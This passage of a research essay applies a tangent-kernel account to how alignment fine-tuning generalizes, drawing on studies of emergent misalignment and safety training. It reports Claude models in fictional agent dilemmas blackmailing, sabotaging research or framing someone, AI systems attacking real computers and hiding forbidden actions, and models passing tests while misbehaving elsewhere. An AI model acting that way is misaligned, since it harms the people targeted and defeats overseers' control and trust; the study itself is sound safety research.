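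Zhang and colleagues then measured how the activations of training and test prompts shifted. They reconstructed the test prompts' shifts at the last token from the average shift of the training prompts and the 128 main directions in which the training prompts' shifts varied. The reconstructed and actual shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. Because the reconstruction includes the average shift, a single change common to all prompts could produce much of this similarity.

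In a comparison more relevant to the kernel, the researchers measured how much each test prompt's activations overlapped, before fine-tuning, with the main directions of the training prompts' activations. At layer 32 of 64, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well they could reconstruct the later shifts, while overlap with random directions explained 3%. In the last layer, the figures were 26% and 4%. The kernel account predicts a strong relationship because the similarity of two inputs' activations is one factor in each layer's contribution to the tangent kernel. The study did not examine the other factor, the similarity of the inputs' gradients, or the kernel itself.

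The researchers also tried different learning-rate schedules to find one that would fit the financial advice equally well but cause less broad misalignment. When tested on at least 200 questions, no run averaged more than about 4 points out of 100 higher than a run with a higher training loss. Plain gradient descent with a fixed kernel would give a similar result, since the schedule mostly affects how fast it approaches the same solution. But different schedules could also lead a nonlinear model to similar solutions, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the runs may have ended in the same local minimum.

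Soligo and colleagues found that models learn to be harmful in general more easily than in only one domain. The bomb example shows how a fixed kernel could produce this difference, since shifting the responses to similar prompts in the same direction has a large eigenvalue, while separating them has a small one. Fine-tuning may also weaken earlier safety training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on even highly rated answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, though badly rated answers caused more.

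### Alignment training that carries over

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for safety training that improves behavior beyond the situations it covers. They used fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models, acting as autonomous agents, could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned behavior after further SFT on different data.

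| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Same kind of data, but more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data achieved the same result as 28 times as much training on dilemmas similar to the test. The advice data was much less like the test, consisting of ordinary conversations in which the user, not the AI, had to decide what to do. It also improved behavior on a broader automated audit, while training on the similar dilemmas did not. This is a serious concern for evaluation, because a model trained on cases like those in a test can pass the test and still misbehave elsewhere.

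The results are compatible with the kernel account, even though it seems to predict that the training examples most similar to the test should help most. Similarity in the tangent kernel doesn't have to match similarity in subject or format, and an example's influence also depends on how much the model has to learn from it. In the first set of similar dilemmas, Claude itself wrote the answers, and the researchers kept those without misaligned actions. If Claude behaved badly in 22% of cases there too, the filter removed that share of its answers, and the rest differ from what it would normally write by only −ln(0.78), or 0.25 nats, spread over an average of 3,000 tokens. The errors that drive training are therefore small on average, so a weak effect is unsurprising even if the kernel similarities are large.

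The other answers contained more new material. For the second set of dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, then removed them before training. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. So the quality of the answers mattered more than how closely the prompts resembled the test. The coefficients in the kernel formula can account for this, but that explanation is an inference because the study did not measure the kernel.

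The researchers think the original misbehavior came from gaps in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They suggest that in situations it didn't cover, Claude reverted to what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. Misalignment was also higher when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Reverting to pretrained behavior closely matches the kernel formula, in which the output stays near f(x; θ₀) wherever similarity to the training examples is low. But a model whose features change during fine-tuning could also revert in this way.

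*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging overall. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. The post describes research priorities and has no controlled comparison like the one in *Teaching Claude Why*, but it draws on a wider range of failures.

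A fixed kernel could account for both broad and narrow generalization. Advice about ethical dilemmas might share features with many situations, while fictional traps might share most of their features with other fictional traps. But until someone measures these similarities, we can choose values for them that fit almost any result. Emergent misalignment also shows that narrow data can have broad effects, so narrowness alone doesn't explain why some alignment training fails to generalize.

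### When earlier training changes the outcome

Training a model on documents before alignment fine-tuning is another way to study how starting weights affect generalization. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a description of how a model should behave. Two models then given identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which Model Spec their documents described.

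The result supports the idea that the starting point decides how trained behavior spreads. However, it doesn't tell us whether the documents changed the kernel. Let D(x) be the difference between the two models' outputs on x before the shared fine-tuning, and X the fine-tuning inputs. If both models have the same fixed kernel, the difference after fine-tuning is

D(x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ D(X).

Where x has little in common with the fine-tuning data X, the original difference between the models' outputs on x remains. Two models could therefore end up with different values even if their features were the same. But if their outputs matched on both x and X before fine-tuning and differed on x afterward, they could not have shared a fixed kernel. Comparing the models' outputs before and after fine-tuning would distinguish these cases.

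Results also differ on how long the effect of such documents lasts. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning on harmless behavior. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after training for reasoning. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned AI.

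Differences in the later training could explain the disagreement. Reinforcement learning on harmless behavior pushes a model in roughly the same direction as the constitution documents, while reasoning training has another purpose and may overwrite what the model learned from the documents. The models, documents and tests also differed, so we can't attribute the disagreement to one cause.

### Measuring the kernel during safety training

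The kernel measurements described in earlier sections come from classification, financial sentiment and mathematics. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of how to reduce over-refusal, uses Ren and Sutherland's decomposition to analyze how training on one prompt affects another. It analyzes only the first token of each answer, where the decomposition applies directly, and approximates the kernel to save memory. A first token can reveal a lot about a refusal, but much less about a long answer in which a model's reasoning leads to a harmful action. The decomposition also uses the kernel at the current training step, so applying it doesn't test whether the kernel stays fixed.

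A direct test could use the data from *Teaching Claude Why*. Before fine-tuning, researchers would compute the kernel between a sample of the advice conversations and prompts from the dilemmas and the broader audit, and use it to predict how the model's answers should change. They would then fine-tune the model, compare its answers with the predictions, and recompute the kernel. If the advice conversations were similar to both kinds of test prompt before training, and the predictions were accurate, a fixed kernel would explain well why the training carried over. If the similarities appeared only during training, the model must have learned new features.

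Researchers would need to repeat the test for each stage of safety training. RLVR left reasoning models much closer to their linearizations than SFT did, so a kernel that predicts the effects of reinforcement learning might fail for SFT on the same prompts.
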